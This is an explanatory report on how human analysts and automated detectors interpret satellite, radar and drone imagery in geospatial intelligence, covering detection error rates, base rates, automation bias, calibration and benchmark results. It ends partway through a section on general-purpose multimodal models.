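# Human judgement and automated analysis of sensor data in geospatial intelligence

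## What geospatial analysts do and what software now does for them

Geospatial intelligence, or GEOINT, is intelligence drawn from imagery and other data tied to a location. US law defines it as the "exploitation and analysis of imagery and geospatial information" to describe physical features and activities on the earth. The National System for Geospatial Intelligence's *Geospatial Intelligence (GEOINT) Basic Doctrine* (2018) explains its three elements. Imagery is the picture. Imagery intelligence is what someone concludes from the picture, for instance that a group of buildings is a weapons factory. Geospatial information is map data such as roads, boundaries, heights and place names. The current statute, on GovInfo, extends geospatial information to features "on or about the earth", which could include objects in orbit.

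The main American producer of geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has more than 15,000 GEOINT professionals, according to its deputy director's testimony to Congress (Markham, 2026, *National Security Space Programs*). Many of them are imagery analysts, trained to interpret overhead images and report what they show. Their main difficulty is the volume of incoming data, which NGA's director expects to more than triple by fiscal year 2032 (Bredenkamp, 2026, *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*). *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown* (Lopez) reports an estimate by Susan Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis, that analysts may spend half their time on familiar activity in places everyone is already watching. She estimated that less than a tenth was left for unfamiliar activity in unfamiliar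 places, which she thought was the best use of a human brain.

Software is meant to take over the routine part of analysts' work. Markham told Congress that automated change detection, feature extraction and pattern recognition now do about 30 percent of "basic analytic work". The testimony does not define that phrase, so the figure gives only a rough sense of scale.

### What the sensors record

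Optical sensors record reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and reasonably clear air, and they cannot image anything under a roof. Panchromatic images are black and white and very detailed. Multispectral images add tens of bands of colour and infrared, which can expose camouflage that looks convincing to the eye.

Infrared sensors record heat, so they work at night. They can detect a vehicle with a warm engine, and thermal infrared can show whether a factory is running. Bad weather degrades them, and they record little contrast between a truck and the ground around it once the truck has cooled to the same temperature.

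Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses and builds an image from their echoes, so it works by day or night and through most weather. A longer antenna gives a sharper image, but a satellite using a wavelength of about 5 centimetres would need an antenna some 4,250 metres long to resolve 10 metres on the ground, according to NASA Earthdata's *What is SAR*. The satellite instead carries a short antenna, and a processor combines the echoes received along its orbit to simulate a long one, called the synthetic aperture.

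A radar image looks different from a photograph, and NASA warns that interpreting it "is not straightforward". Calm water and other smooth surfaces come out black, and the tops of tall objects "lay over" whatever stands next to them. The Alaska Satellite Facility explains that buildings and metal objects show up as bright spots, and that steep features cast a radar shadow where the beam cannot reach. A truck parked close to a tall building can therefore vanish from the image, either because the building's echo lands on top of the truck's on the side facing the radar, or because the truck sits in the building's shadow on the far side.

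Full-motion video, usually from drones, records many frames a second in visible light or infrared. It lets an analyst follow one vehicle for hours and learn its pattern of movement. However, the field of view is narrow, and the aircraft has to fly near the target, which hostile air defences may prevent. Satellites can reach any country but pass over only at intervals, so a vehicle park that is empty in the morning image may have been full at midnight.

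### From a parked vehicle to a judgement

Annotating even a simple GEOINT product can involve a good deal of work. The National System for Geospatial Intelligence's doctrine gives the example of an image of a facility and its parking lot, with notes on the type of facility, the number of cars compared with the usual number, and an estimate of how many people are inside and what they may be doing.

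| Step | Question at the vehicle park | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is there a vehicle here? | Routine |
| Classify | Is it a car, a truck or a tank? | Routine for broad classes |
| Identify the type | Which model of tank? | Sometimes, with sharp images and detailed training data |
| Notice change | Are there more than usual? | Routine |
| Infer function | What is the building for? | Suggests labels from appearance; analysts decide |
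| Judge intent | Is the unit preparing to leave? | Left to analysts |
| State confidence | How sure is this, and on what evidence? | Left to analysts; software gives only a score |

The first three steps depend heavily on how sharp the image is. Leachtenauer gives a version of the Johnson criteria, a rule of thumb that measures sharpness by how many pairs of light and dark lines an observer could resolve across the target. For an even chance of success, an observer needs about one pair to detect a military vehicle, four to recognise it as a tank, a personnel carrier or a truck, and 6.4 to identify the model. Each pair takes at least two pixels, so for a vehicle three metres wide, pixels can be no wider than about 1.5 metres for detection, 40 centimetres for recognition and 23 centimetres for identification.

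*Resolution Comparison* (Pike, 1997) gives a similar threshold for identification, 25 centimetres, but a looser one for recognition, one metre. It lists only detection as possible with 2.5-metre imagery. Both rules are approximate, but resolution does limit what anyone can get from an image. If the pixels are too coarse to separate two models of tank, neither an analyst nor a computer can tell them apart by shape alone.

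How precisely an object must be identified depends on the purpose of the analysis. Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), points out in *Sensing the Threat* that most analysis only requires knowing that an object is a tank or a truck. Choosing targets can require telling a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian-made tanks, and that takes finely labelled training data, which becomes outdated as armies modify their equipment. The NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page lists identification among the tasks its software does automatically, without indicating how fine the distinctions are.

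Pierson calls two functions of the software proven, detecting change and tracking objects over time. To detect change, the software compares a new image with a baseline and flags the differences. It will report, for example, that a vehicle park holds ninety vehicles when forty is normal, but the count doesn't show whether the increase is a mobilisation or a delivery of new trucks.

The building's function is harder to determine, because an overhead image shows mostly roof. Software can help by labelling a structure from its appearance. *The Rise of Augmented Analysis*, by Lindenbaum, Lewis and colleagues, describes a public dataset that developers use to train models for this task. It contains more than a million satellite image chips in 63 categories, such as hospital, police station and shopping mall. Analysts also look for evidence outside the image. In an example from the doctrine, an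 analyst recognises two aircraft as belonging to a particular country, looks up the exact model in unclassified publications, then searches classified reporting to see whether such aircraft have been there before and whether their arrival fits some military or political event.

Analysts are most reluctant to let software judge intent. Kalweit said they welcomed help with change detection, object identification and alternative hypotheses, but that friction would begin if a machine were to "spit out 'this is what it means'". Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, described the same division of work in June 2026, according to Dille's report for the news site MeriTalk. Computer vision processes the images first and helps analysts choose which ones to look at, and the analysts then work out what they mean.

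The division of work between analysts and software is not fixed, though. By June 2025 NGA was circulating some products that no person had touched, labelled "machine-generated GEOINT". According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the label shows whether a machine did the exploitation (the reading of the image), the dissemination or both. Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said that targeting, warning and navigational safety may still need a person to double-check.

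An analyst who reports that a unit is about to move also has to say how confident they are in the judgement and where it comes from, and usually wants a second source. An official told Defense One (2025) that "you're always looking for some corroboration" before calling an identification positive. AI tools generally do not communicate confidence levels, the reliability of sources or uncertainty in the way intelligence products do, according to speakers at a July 2026 event that the trade and education body USGIF summarised in its *Mission Focus*.

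### From photo interpreters to Project Maven

In October 1962 photo interpreters at the US National Photographic Interpretation Center found Soviet missiles in Cuba. According to Pierson, the centre was already interested in computers because its analysts had more film than they could handle. Through the 1980s and 1990s engineers built automatic target recognition systems, which searched for features programmers had specified in advance. These systems brought small gains, but a change in weather, lighting or terrain could cause them to make mistakes. This experience strengthened a belief among analysts that only people could interpret a complicated scene.

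The change came with deep learning, in which a many-layered neural network learns from labelled examples which features are useful. Lindenbaum and colleagues date the surge of research to 2012, when a network called AlexNet competed in a well-known image recognition contest. In 2017 Bob Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, set up the team behind Project Maven because drones were producing video faster than analysts could watch it. Maven applied deep learning to a single task, detecting objects, and was in operational use by early 2018. The name now refers both to NGA Maven, which the agency took over in January 2023 and which supplies computer vision detections, and to the Maven Smart System, the software in which military users work with those detections.

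### How a detector works, and how it errs

A detector is a computer vision model that marks objects in an image and gives each one a confidence score. To build one for vehicles, annotators go through thousands of images, draw a box round every vehicle and attach a label such as "truck". Training then repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the network until its boxes and labels match the annotators' as closely as possible. Pierson notes that negative examples, which are pictures of things that are not vehicles, are often as important as positive ones, since without them a model has little from which to learn that a shipping container is not a lorry. According to NGA's page, the agency has planned a labelling effort worth more than $700 million. Even with this labelling, a detector trained on summer images of desert bases may do badly on a snowbound one. This difference between training data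 and data in use is called domain shift.

After training, the model processes new images in a step called inference, which "yields detections", as Whitworth put it in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*. Each detection consists of a bounding box (a rectangle round the object), a class and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Users rarely see every detection, because somebody sets a threshold, perhaps 0.5, and the software hides any that score lower.

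Boxes that score 0.8 can be expected to be right eight times in ten only if someone has compared the scores with the truth and adjusted them to fit. The score also differs from an analyst's confidence, which covers the sources and the reasoning as well as the picture. Pierson finds that US agencies have only limited doctrine on how to handle such scores.

To measure a detector's errors, testers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. A detection usually counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a human-drawn box well enough; a common rule is that the area the two boxes share must be at least half of the area they cover together. A detection with no real target behind it is a false positive. A target that the detector fails to mark is a false negative, or miss. Precision is the share of detections that are real targets, and recall is the share of real targets that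 the detector finds:

precision = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + false positives)

recall = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + misses)

Suppose the vehicle park and the streets around it hold exactly 100 vehicles. The same detector might give these results at three thresholds (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Correct detections | False positives | Misses | Precision | Recall |
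|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92 | 46 | 8 | 67% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 3 | 40 | 95% | 60% |

Raising the threshold removes false alarms but makes the detector miss more real vehicles, so the right setting depends on the task. Someone watching for the first sign of a mobilisation would probably accept the top row, but someone choosing what to bomb could not. In the middle row, the detector draws 100 boxes for 100 vehicles, so the total is correct even though 18 of the boxes are wrong and 18 vehicles have no box. These errors are harmless to an analyst who only wants to compare today's total with last week's, but they matter a great deal to one who needs to know where each vehicle is. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of images or places that contain a target, so precision measured in a crowded vehicle park does not apply to a search of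 empty countryside.

Analysts' time is often the limit. Gina Hurtado, an NGA programme manager, told the USGIF event that modern models detect objects very well but that organisations now have far more detections than analysts can validate. Hurtado proposed having a second model check the first, with people reviewing only the higher-confidence results. Unless the second model is good at recovering real targets with low scores, this has the same effect as moving down the table. Analysts see fewer false alarms, but they also never see the additional real targets that are missed.

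### Levels of automation

Precision and recall do not easily show how much of the work a machine is doing. In USGIF's 2019 report on the state of the field, Lindenbaum and colleagues borrowed an idea from the car industry, which grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Their test case was mapping after a hurricane. After Hurricane Maria hit the Caribbean in 2017, more than 5,300 volunteers spent about five weeks tracing over 950,000 building outlines by hand, while relief workers waited to learn where people lived.

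At Level 0 people do all of this with ordinary mapping software. At Level 1 a model gives a rough count of a broad class of object, for uses that can tolerate large errors. At Level 2 it automates one task and suggests a result, such as a box around a building or a label. At Level 3 it produces the whole outline and a specific label, and a person assesses them. At Level 4 it automates the labelling within a limited area, though the output still goes to a person, and at Level 5 it does so for the entire globe. According to the article, the public datasets of the time could support Levels 1 and 2.

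For the vehicle park, a total with no boxes would be Level 1, and boxes for an analyst to confirm would be Level 2. The scale is useful for making people specify which task they want automated and how much error they can tolerate. But it covers only labelling. Even at Level 5 the machine only identifies each object, and the scale does not include the steps from function to intent. The value of Levels 2 and 3 also depends on how well a person checks the suggestions, and the scale covers little of that.

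### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

People who check a machine's output can fall into automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The paper describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows an incorrect cue. For example, a detector might mark a row of covered crates as trucks, and the analyst reports trucks although the shadows are the wrong shape. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The detector might miss three missile launchers at the edge of the image, and an analyst who would have found them unaided never looks there.

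The best-known early demonstration of automation bias is a 1992 flight simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of pilots who used a traditional checklist (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*). Some researchers think people save effort by relying on the automated cue instead of searching properly, while others blame excessive trust in the machine. The 2026 paper uses this difference to distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which the person never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person knows of it but follows the machine anyway. The two forms would presumably need different remedies. Making an analyst open the original image, for example, might help with the weak form but do nothing for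 the strong one.

Jovchevski and colleagues also define automation bias narrowly. Under their definition, it occurs only when contrary evidence was available, and errors caused by an unreasonable workload may not count either. That makes sense for deciding whom to blame, but it is less helpful for estimating how often reports are wrong, because a report of a nonexistent truck is false whether the analyst was careless or had only four seconds to look. It is therefore more useful here to define automation bias broadly, as relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, whatever the reason.

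The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people reject an automated output that is more reliable than the alternative. Jovchevski and colleagues cite 2015 work by Berkeley Dietvorst and others on people who discount an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. An analyst who has watched the detector mistake a shed for a lorry might switch it off, count by hand and get a less accurate total. How often people agree with the machine is not enough to identify either failure. An analyst who overrules nine detections in ten is averse if most of them were real vehicles, but is doing the job correctly if most were sheds.

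## What error theory predicts when targets are rare

Signal detection theory describes mathematically how to answer yes or no on uncertain evidence. It began in the 1950s with electronic signals, and researchers have since applied it to radiologists and airport baggage screeners. It suits image search well because the same problem arises when a detector scores an image tile and when an analyst examines an unclear shape.

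The theory reduces the evidence to a single number, as the psychologist Michael Landy explains in *Signal Detection Theory*. For a detector that number is the score. Tiles with a missile launcher tend to score higher than tiles without one, but a launcher half hidden by trees may score low and a fuel lorry may score high, so the two distributions overlap. In the standard version both are bell curves of the same width, and the gap between them is the sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"):

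d′ = (mean score with a target − mean score without one) ÷ standard deviation of either group

When d′ is zero, the score carries no information about whether a target is present. Sharper images or a better model can raise d′. Moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged and only trades missed targets for false alarms, or the reverse, as at the vehicle park.

### Where the threshold should go

The best threshold depends on how common targets are and what each error costs. Reporting a target is the cheaper choice, on average, when the probability that it is there times the cost of a miss exceeds the probability that it isn't times the cost of a false alarm. Bayes' rule turns this into a condition on the evidence:

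L > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [F ÷ M]

Here L is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as often this score occurs among tiles with a target as among tiles without one. The base rate is p, F is how much worse a false alarm is than getting that tile right, and M is how much worse a miss is than getting that tile right. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit the result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954.

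Suppose one tile in a thousand holds a launcher. The first bracket is then 999, so if the two errors are equally serious, a score is worth reporting only if it is at least 999 times as common among launcher tiles as among empty ones. If a miss is a thousand times as serious as a false alarm, the required ratio drops to about 1. Landy notes that baggage screeners and radiologists face this conflict, since rare targets call for a strict threshold and serious misses call for a lenient one, and that people are poor at choosing a threshold when targets are rare.

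### Ten launchers in 10,000 tiles

An invented example shows how much the base rate matters. An analyst has 10,000 image tiles to search, and 10 of them contain a launcher. The detector marks 95 percent of the tiles that contain a launcher (its recall) and 2 percent of the empty tiles (its false-alarm rate). The analyst then checks the marked tiles, accepting 95 percent of the true detections and 5 percent of the false ones.

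| Stage | Tiles with a launcher | Tiles without | Share with a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tiles | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Marked by the detector | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| Accepted by the analyst | 9 | 10 | 47% |

More than half of the launchers in the final report do not exist, even though the detector and the analyst each err on at most one in twenty tiles with a launcher and at most one in twenty without.

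If the scores follow bell curves, this detector has a d′ of about 3.7, and its threshold is right if a miss is roughly 470 times as bad as a false alarm. If the two were equally bad, the formula would give a higher threshold, at which the detector would make only one false alarm but find only about five of the ten launchers.

Real searches look much like this. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) searched about 90,000 square kilometres of south-east China, an area with 16 known missile sites. Their detector, which had averaged over 99 percent accuracy in validation, found all 16 sites along with 338 false ones, a precision of 4.5 percent. They then ran separate detectors for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles at each candidate location, and combining the results cut the false sites to 39 without losing a real one.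 However, they tried more than 200 combinations and chose the best performers on the same 16 sites, so the method would probably do less well in a new search.

A test score can hide these effects if the test contains too many targets. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that searches satellite radar images for internal waves, which travel below the sea surface and leave bands of rough and smooth water above. On a test where half the scenes contained waves, the model's precision was 79 percent. In operation, where about one scene in twenty did, it was 19 percent at the same threshold. The change in base rate accounts for nearly all of the fall. With a recall of 96 percent, the test result implies a false-alarm rate of about 25 percent, which would give a precision of about 17 percent at one scene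 in twenty. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 increased operational precision to 46 percent but reduced recall from 96 to 82 percent.

### How many hours it saves

A detector that raises this many false alarms can still be worth using because it leaves the analyst far fewer tiles to examine. In the launcher example, the analyst looks at about 210 tiles instead of 10,000, a reduction of 98 percent. The reduction in hours could be much smaller, because it depends on how long the analyst takes to dismiss each false alarm.

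The time needed to check a candidate varies enormously. In an earlier search of the same part of China, which Cannaday and colleagues summarise, people reviewed some 2,100 candidate sites in 42 minutes, or just over a second each. This was 81 times faster than searching the whole area by eye. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (Růžička, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports times for analysts who look for methane leaks in data from a NASA instrument on the International Space Station. Scanning a scene took 0.61 minutes on average. Rejecting a false alarm took 10.25 minutes, because the analyst often had to study the site in sharper imagery and check earlier scenes. Confirming and outlining a real plume took 26 minutes.

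With the methane timings, reading all 10,000 launcher tiles would take about 102 hours, and checking the detector's marks would take about 38. The detector would therefore save more than 60 hours, or 62 percent of the work rather than 98 percent. If the false-alarm rate were 6 percent instead of 2, dismissing false alarms would take as long as reading every tile. These comparisons slightly understate the detector's savings, because someone reading every tile would also stop to investigate doubtful ones, and the methane figures leave out false alarms that are obvious at a glance.

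Růžička and colleagues avoided the problem by using a very strict threshold. Their system raised only 46 alerts in its first three months, of which 43 were correct. The strict threshold also makes it miss many smaller plumes, which is reasonable when looking for the largest leaks but would be less so when counting launchers.

### What a second reader adds

So far the analyst has looked only where the detector pointed. Suppose instead that the detector finds 90 percent of targets, and that an analyst who reads every tile without seeing the marks finds 70 percent (these figures are invented too). If their errors are independent, the analyst will find 70 percent of the targets that the detector missed, and together they find 97 percent:

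0.90 + (0.10 × 0.70) = 0.97

If the analyst sees the detector's marks first, they may search less thoroughly, as people tend to do when an aid has already been over an image. If they then find only 30 percent of the targets the detector missed, the total found falls to 93 percent. An analyst who opens only the marked tiles cannot find more than 90 percent, however skilled they are. But this is the only one of the three arrangements that saves much time, because in the other two somebody still reads all 10,000 tiles.

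In these totals, a target counts as found if either reader reports it. The totals hold only if the analyst never rejects a correct mark. If the analyst rejects 5 percent of correct marks, as in the launcher example, 93 percent falls to 88.5 and 90 percent falls to 85.5. Requiring both readers to find a target independently would remove many false alarms, but they would catch only 63 percent of targets.

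*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* reports real counts from medicine. Two radiologists and three AI products read 3,902 scans for bleeding in the skull, and 176 turned out to show it. Together, the products caught 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. The second radiologist caught 16 of those, leaving eight that only the products found. The true number of bleeds may have been higher than 176, because the study adjudicated only the scans that at least one radiologist or product had flagged and counted the rest as healthy.

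Seeing the machine's answer first may also matter in practice. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared mammograms that an AI had read first with mammograms that a radiologist had read first. The AI and the radiologists each had a recall of about 84 percent alone, but the AI wrongly flagged 28.5 percent of the cancer-free mammograms and the radiologists 15.5 percent. After a second radiologist had made the final decision, recall was 90.7 percent when a radiologist had read first and 85.2 percent when the AI had. The AI's recall alone could plausibly be anywhere from 76 to 91 percent, so the size of the gap is quite uncertain.

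### Errors that both readers share

The 97 percent figure depends on the analyst and the detector missing different targets. They can miss the same ones even if they never see each other's work. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood describes models of backup systems in which components fail together because some conditions are harder than others for all of them.

Suppose there are 100 launchers, 80 in the open and 20 under netting. The detector finds all 80 in the open and 10 under netting, for a total of 90. The analyst finds 64 in the open and 6 under netting, for a total of 70. These overall rates are the same as before, but now the launchers that the detector misses are all under netting, where the analyst finds only 30 percent. Together they therefore find 93 launchers instead of 97. This loss is as large as the one from showing the analyst the marks first,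 and controlling who looks first would not recover it.

There is good evidence that the same images are hard for people and machines. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, mixed 190 photographs of skin lesions that their neural networks persistently misclassified with 80 that every network classified correctly. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, diagnosed them all. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the correct diagnosis was 0.61 on the easy images and 0.08 on the hard ones. Blur and other image quality problems were part of the reason, and satellite images have similar problems with haze, shadow and coarse pixels.

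The overlap is far from total. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of image recognition under unfamiliar conditions, measured how far people and models err on the same images, again with 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement, and found values between 0.15 and 0.45. So a human reader adds something, but less than the calculation that assumes independent errors predicts. An agency most wants a second reader for hard cases, but *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) argues that independence is most plausible for easy ones, where human mistakes are more like random slips.

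Replacing the person with another model may not help. In one of their test sets, Pinelo and colleagues found that every type of model missed the same 34 of 865 scenes with waves. Lowering the threshold within the range they considered recovered none of them. Having a third person settle disagreements has a similar limit. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* points out that arbitration can correct the AI's errors only if the human readers don't share them. A launcher that both the AI and the human reader miss would not go to arbitration, because they don't disagree about it.

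Software and analysts also share some false alarms. The 200 false marks in the launcher example are on the empty tiles that look most like launchers, so an analyst who would accept 5 percent of ordinary empty tiles might accept 20 percent of these. The final report would then contain 9 real launchers and 40 false ones.

Agreement between the detector and the analyst is also weaker evidence when both rely on the same feature of the image. Suppose that one tile in a thousand contains a launcher, and that a long shape on a trailer is 20 times more common in tiles with launchers than in tiles without. The detector marks the shape and the analyst agrees. If these were independent findings, the combined likelihood ratio would be 20 × 20 = 400, and the chance of a real launcher would be 29 percent. If both are reacting to the same shape, the ratio is still 20 and the chance is 2 percent.

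*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models the effects of this double counting. In the model, a person who ignores the overlap can do worse with a machine than without one, and when the overlap is large, a more capable machine can make the results even worse. Some undertrust can protect such a person, because discounting the machine's answer partly cancels the double counting. An analyst who gives a detector less weight than its test scores seem to justify is therefore not necessarily showing algorithm aversion.

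### When the conditions change

These calculations also treat the detector's accuracy as fixed, but the wave-detection service shows that it can change quickly. Pinelo and colleagues built a better model and fixed its threshold in advance. On a sealed test set with a realistic share of waves, its precision was 93 percent. On scenes that experts had checked over roughly the next ten days, precision at the same threshold was 81 percent, and the false-alarm rate had risen from 0.3 to 1 percent. In live use that summer, precision was 79 percent and recall was 67 percent, below the recall target of 80 percent. Nobody was trying to deceive that model, and an army that hides its launchers or builds decoys could presumably reduce a detector's accuracy more.

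The base rate is no easier to estimate. The service's experts mostly review scenes that the model already scores highly, so their confirmations are a poor guide to how common waves are in the whole archive. Military searches have the same problem, since the number of launchers is often what the analyst is trying to find out. If the 10,000 tiles held two launchers instead of ten, the detector's precision would fall from 4.5 percent to under 1 percent, but the screen would look almost the same, with about 200 marks instead of 210.

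### What a score of 0.9 means

A detector is calibrated if 90 percent of its detections scoring 0.9 are real, and likewise at every other score. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives an example of a network that judged whether images contained a vehicle and gave scores too close to 0 and 1. A fitted curve corrected the scores by moving them towards the middle.

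A detector's calibration holds only at the base rate of the data used to calibrate it. If a score of 0.9 is right 90 percent of the time on a test where half the tiles contain launchers, the odds of a launcher at that score are 9 to 1. If one tile in a thousand contains a launcher and nothing else changes, the odds become 9 to 999, and the same score means a probability of just under 1 percent. An analyst who reads the score as "90 percent sure" would overestimate the probability by a factor of about a hundred.

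If testers know the new base rate, they can recalibrate for it. This is worth doing because a threshold based on the consequences of each type of error needs well-calibrated probabilities. Recalibration does not make the detector better at telling launchers from lorries, because the usual methods rescale the scores without changing their order. At any given recall, the analyst gets the same detections and the same precision as before.

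According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a detector used in unfamiliar conditions (domain shift) may become overconfident or underconfident, by different amounts for different classes and sizes of object, and this is hard to correct without labelled images from the new setting. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment with foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the scores, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. The paper also warns that a threshold chosen on familiar data does not guarantee a particular miss rate in new conditions.

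Even perfectly calibrated scores cover only what the detector has marked. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that a missed object has no score, and *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that ordinary detectors give no probability that an unmarked area is empty. Analysts who want to know how likely it is that an unmarked stretch of forest contains no launchers have to work it out from the detector's recall and the base rate, if they know both.

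## How well automated analysis performs in published tests

Most of the public evidence on automated image analysis comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of labelled images that researchers use to compare models. In tests published in 2026, specialised models were good at finding planes and cars in overhead photographs but less good at counting buildings damaged in a disaster. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra could answer some questions about a satellite image but were poor at marking where things were. The published results include no human scores for the same tasks. Two other studies compare machines with people in searches for missile sites in China and for ruins in Peru.

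### Finding objects

DOTA, a set of overhead photographs, is a common benchmark for detectors. Its first version has 2,806 images and 188,282 labelled objects in 15 categories, according to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026). The categories include planes, ships, vehicles, harbours and swimming pools. Objects seen from above point in every direction, and an upright box around a diagonally parked lorry would contain mostly tarmac. The annotators therefore drew tilted boxes, which fit aerial scenes better than upright ones, as *OBB-PBD* (2026) explains.

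*RMK RetinaNet* (2026) describes a detector with a mean average precision of 70.4 percent on DOTA. It scored 91.7 percent on a set containing only planes and cars, and 68.8 percent on a set of ship images in four categories. A small detector in the YOLO26 family scored 50.2 percent on DOTA, probably because it was measured with a stricter version of the metric.

Both scores start from intersection over union (IoU), the formal name for the overlap between the detector's box and the human-drawn one. The same error in position lowers the IoU more for a small object than for a large one. Suppose a truck is six metres long and the detector's box is the right size but one metre too far forward. The boxes share five of the seven metres they cover together, so the IoU is 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71. If the box is two metres out, the IoU drops to 0.5, and the detection only just counts under the usual rule. The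 same two-metre error on a building 60 metres long would give an IoU of 0.94.

To calculate average precision, testers rank a detector's marks from the highest score to the lowest and work down the list. At each correct mark they note the precision so far. They then average these figures over all the real targets, with a zero for each target the detector never found. Suppose there are four trucks and the detector makes five marks, of which the first, second and fourth are correct:

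average precision = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.69

Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average of this figure across all categories. The stricter version repeats the calculation at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results, as *LOGOS* (2026) explains. The YOLO26 score uses the stricter version. DOTA scores more often use a threshold of 0.5 alone, which presumably accounts for much of the gap.

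An mAP score summarises a detector's performance across every threshold, whereas an analyst works at one. A score of 70 percent therefore does not mean that the detector finds 70 percent of vehicles, or that 30 percent of its detections are wrong. The score also gives each category equal weight, so a detector that is excellent on planes and poor on bridges can get the same score as one that is mediocre on both. An agency that cares about one type of vehicle needs the precision and recall for that type, at the threshold it plans to use.

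### Counting damaged buildings

Damage assessment is a form of change detection because it compares images from before and after a disaster. In *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery*, Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested automated damage assessment on 1,927 pairs of colour satellite images from 15 floods, fires, storms and other disasters. Each pair covers a square about 820 metres across. Their system, SIREN, finds the buildings in the earlier image, classifies the damage to each by comparing its appearance in the two images, and counts the results with ordinary code. They compared SIREN with two general-purpose models and with models that other researchers had pretrained on overhead imagery, including SatlasPretrain.

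The table gives the average error in the count for each pair of images. The first column of figures is the error from always answering zero, which equals the average true count.

| What the model counted | Always zero | SIREN | SatlasPretrain | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged buildings | 9.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Destroyed buildings | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
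| Blocked road segments | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Destroyed homes | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 1.81 |

The best system was off by about three buildings, when the average image had nine damaged ones. On questions about blocked roads and destroyed homes, GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than a program that always answers zero. SatlasPretrain also did slightly worse than that program on destroyed homes, although the researchers had trained it for that question.

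As at the vehicle park, false positives and misses cancel out in a total, so these figures are a poor guide to accuracy for individual buildings. Gupta and colleagues chose SIREN's thresholds to make the totals as accurate as possible, which makes such cancelling more likely.

SIREN is also much faster than the general-purpose models. The researchers estimate that it would take about 1.6 minutes to answer eight such questions about 100 square kilometres, compared with an hour and a half for Claude Opus 5.5 and four hours for GPT-6.1 Sol.

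*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human experts still make most of the damage maps that emergency services use. It also finds that published scores are hard to compare because researchers define the task differently. Some models label each pixel, others a small crop of the image, and others each building. If the only labels for a crop are "damaged" and "not damaged", an intact house and an empty field are both labelled "not damaged". A model could then score well without showing responders whether any buildings are still standing.

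### Reading radar images

Radar has fewer public test images, and the scores are harder to interpret. *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) cites a method that reached 96 percent accuracy on MSTAR, a set of airborne radar images from the 1990s with 15 classes of target, such as tanks and armoured personnel carriers. But the method only had to name the vehicle in a small image that already showed one, and did not have to find it in a whole landscape.

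In the most recent overview, *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) rated 115 models with some relevance to radar. Among the 40 that combine images with language, those built specifically for radar did not do significantly better on radar tasks than those trained on a mixture of radar and other overhead images. Chen and colleagues attribute this largely to a shortage of public, labelled radar data. However, they compiled scores from the original publications and did not rerun the models, so differences between tests could hide a real advantage. They also think researchers have not yet tested radar language models enough on counting, precise location or fine distinctions between targets, which are the tasks an analyst would most want help with.

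### Asking a general-purpose model

An analyst could in principle ask a multimodal model, which accepts both images and text, to find trucks instead of using a specialised detector. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other general-purpose models on 34 visual abilities. GPT-6 Astra was better than a specialised detector at finding objects in ordinary photographs, scoring 89.1 to the detector's 78.4 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

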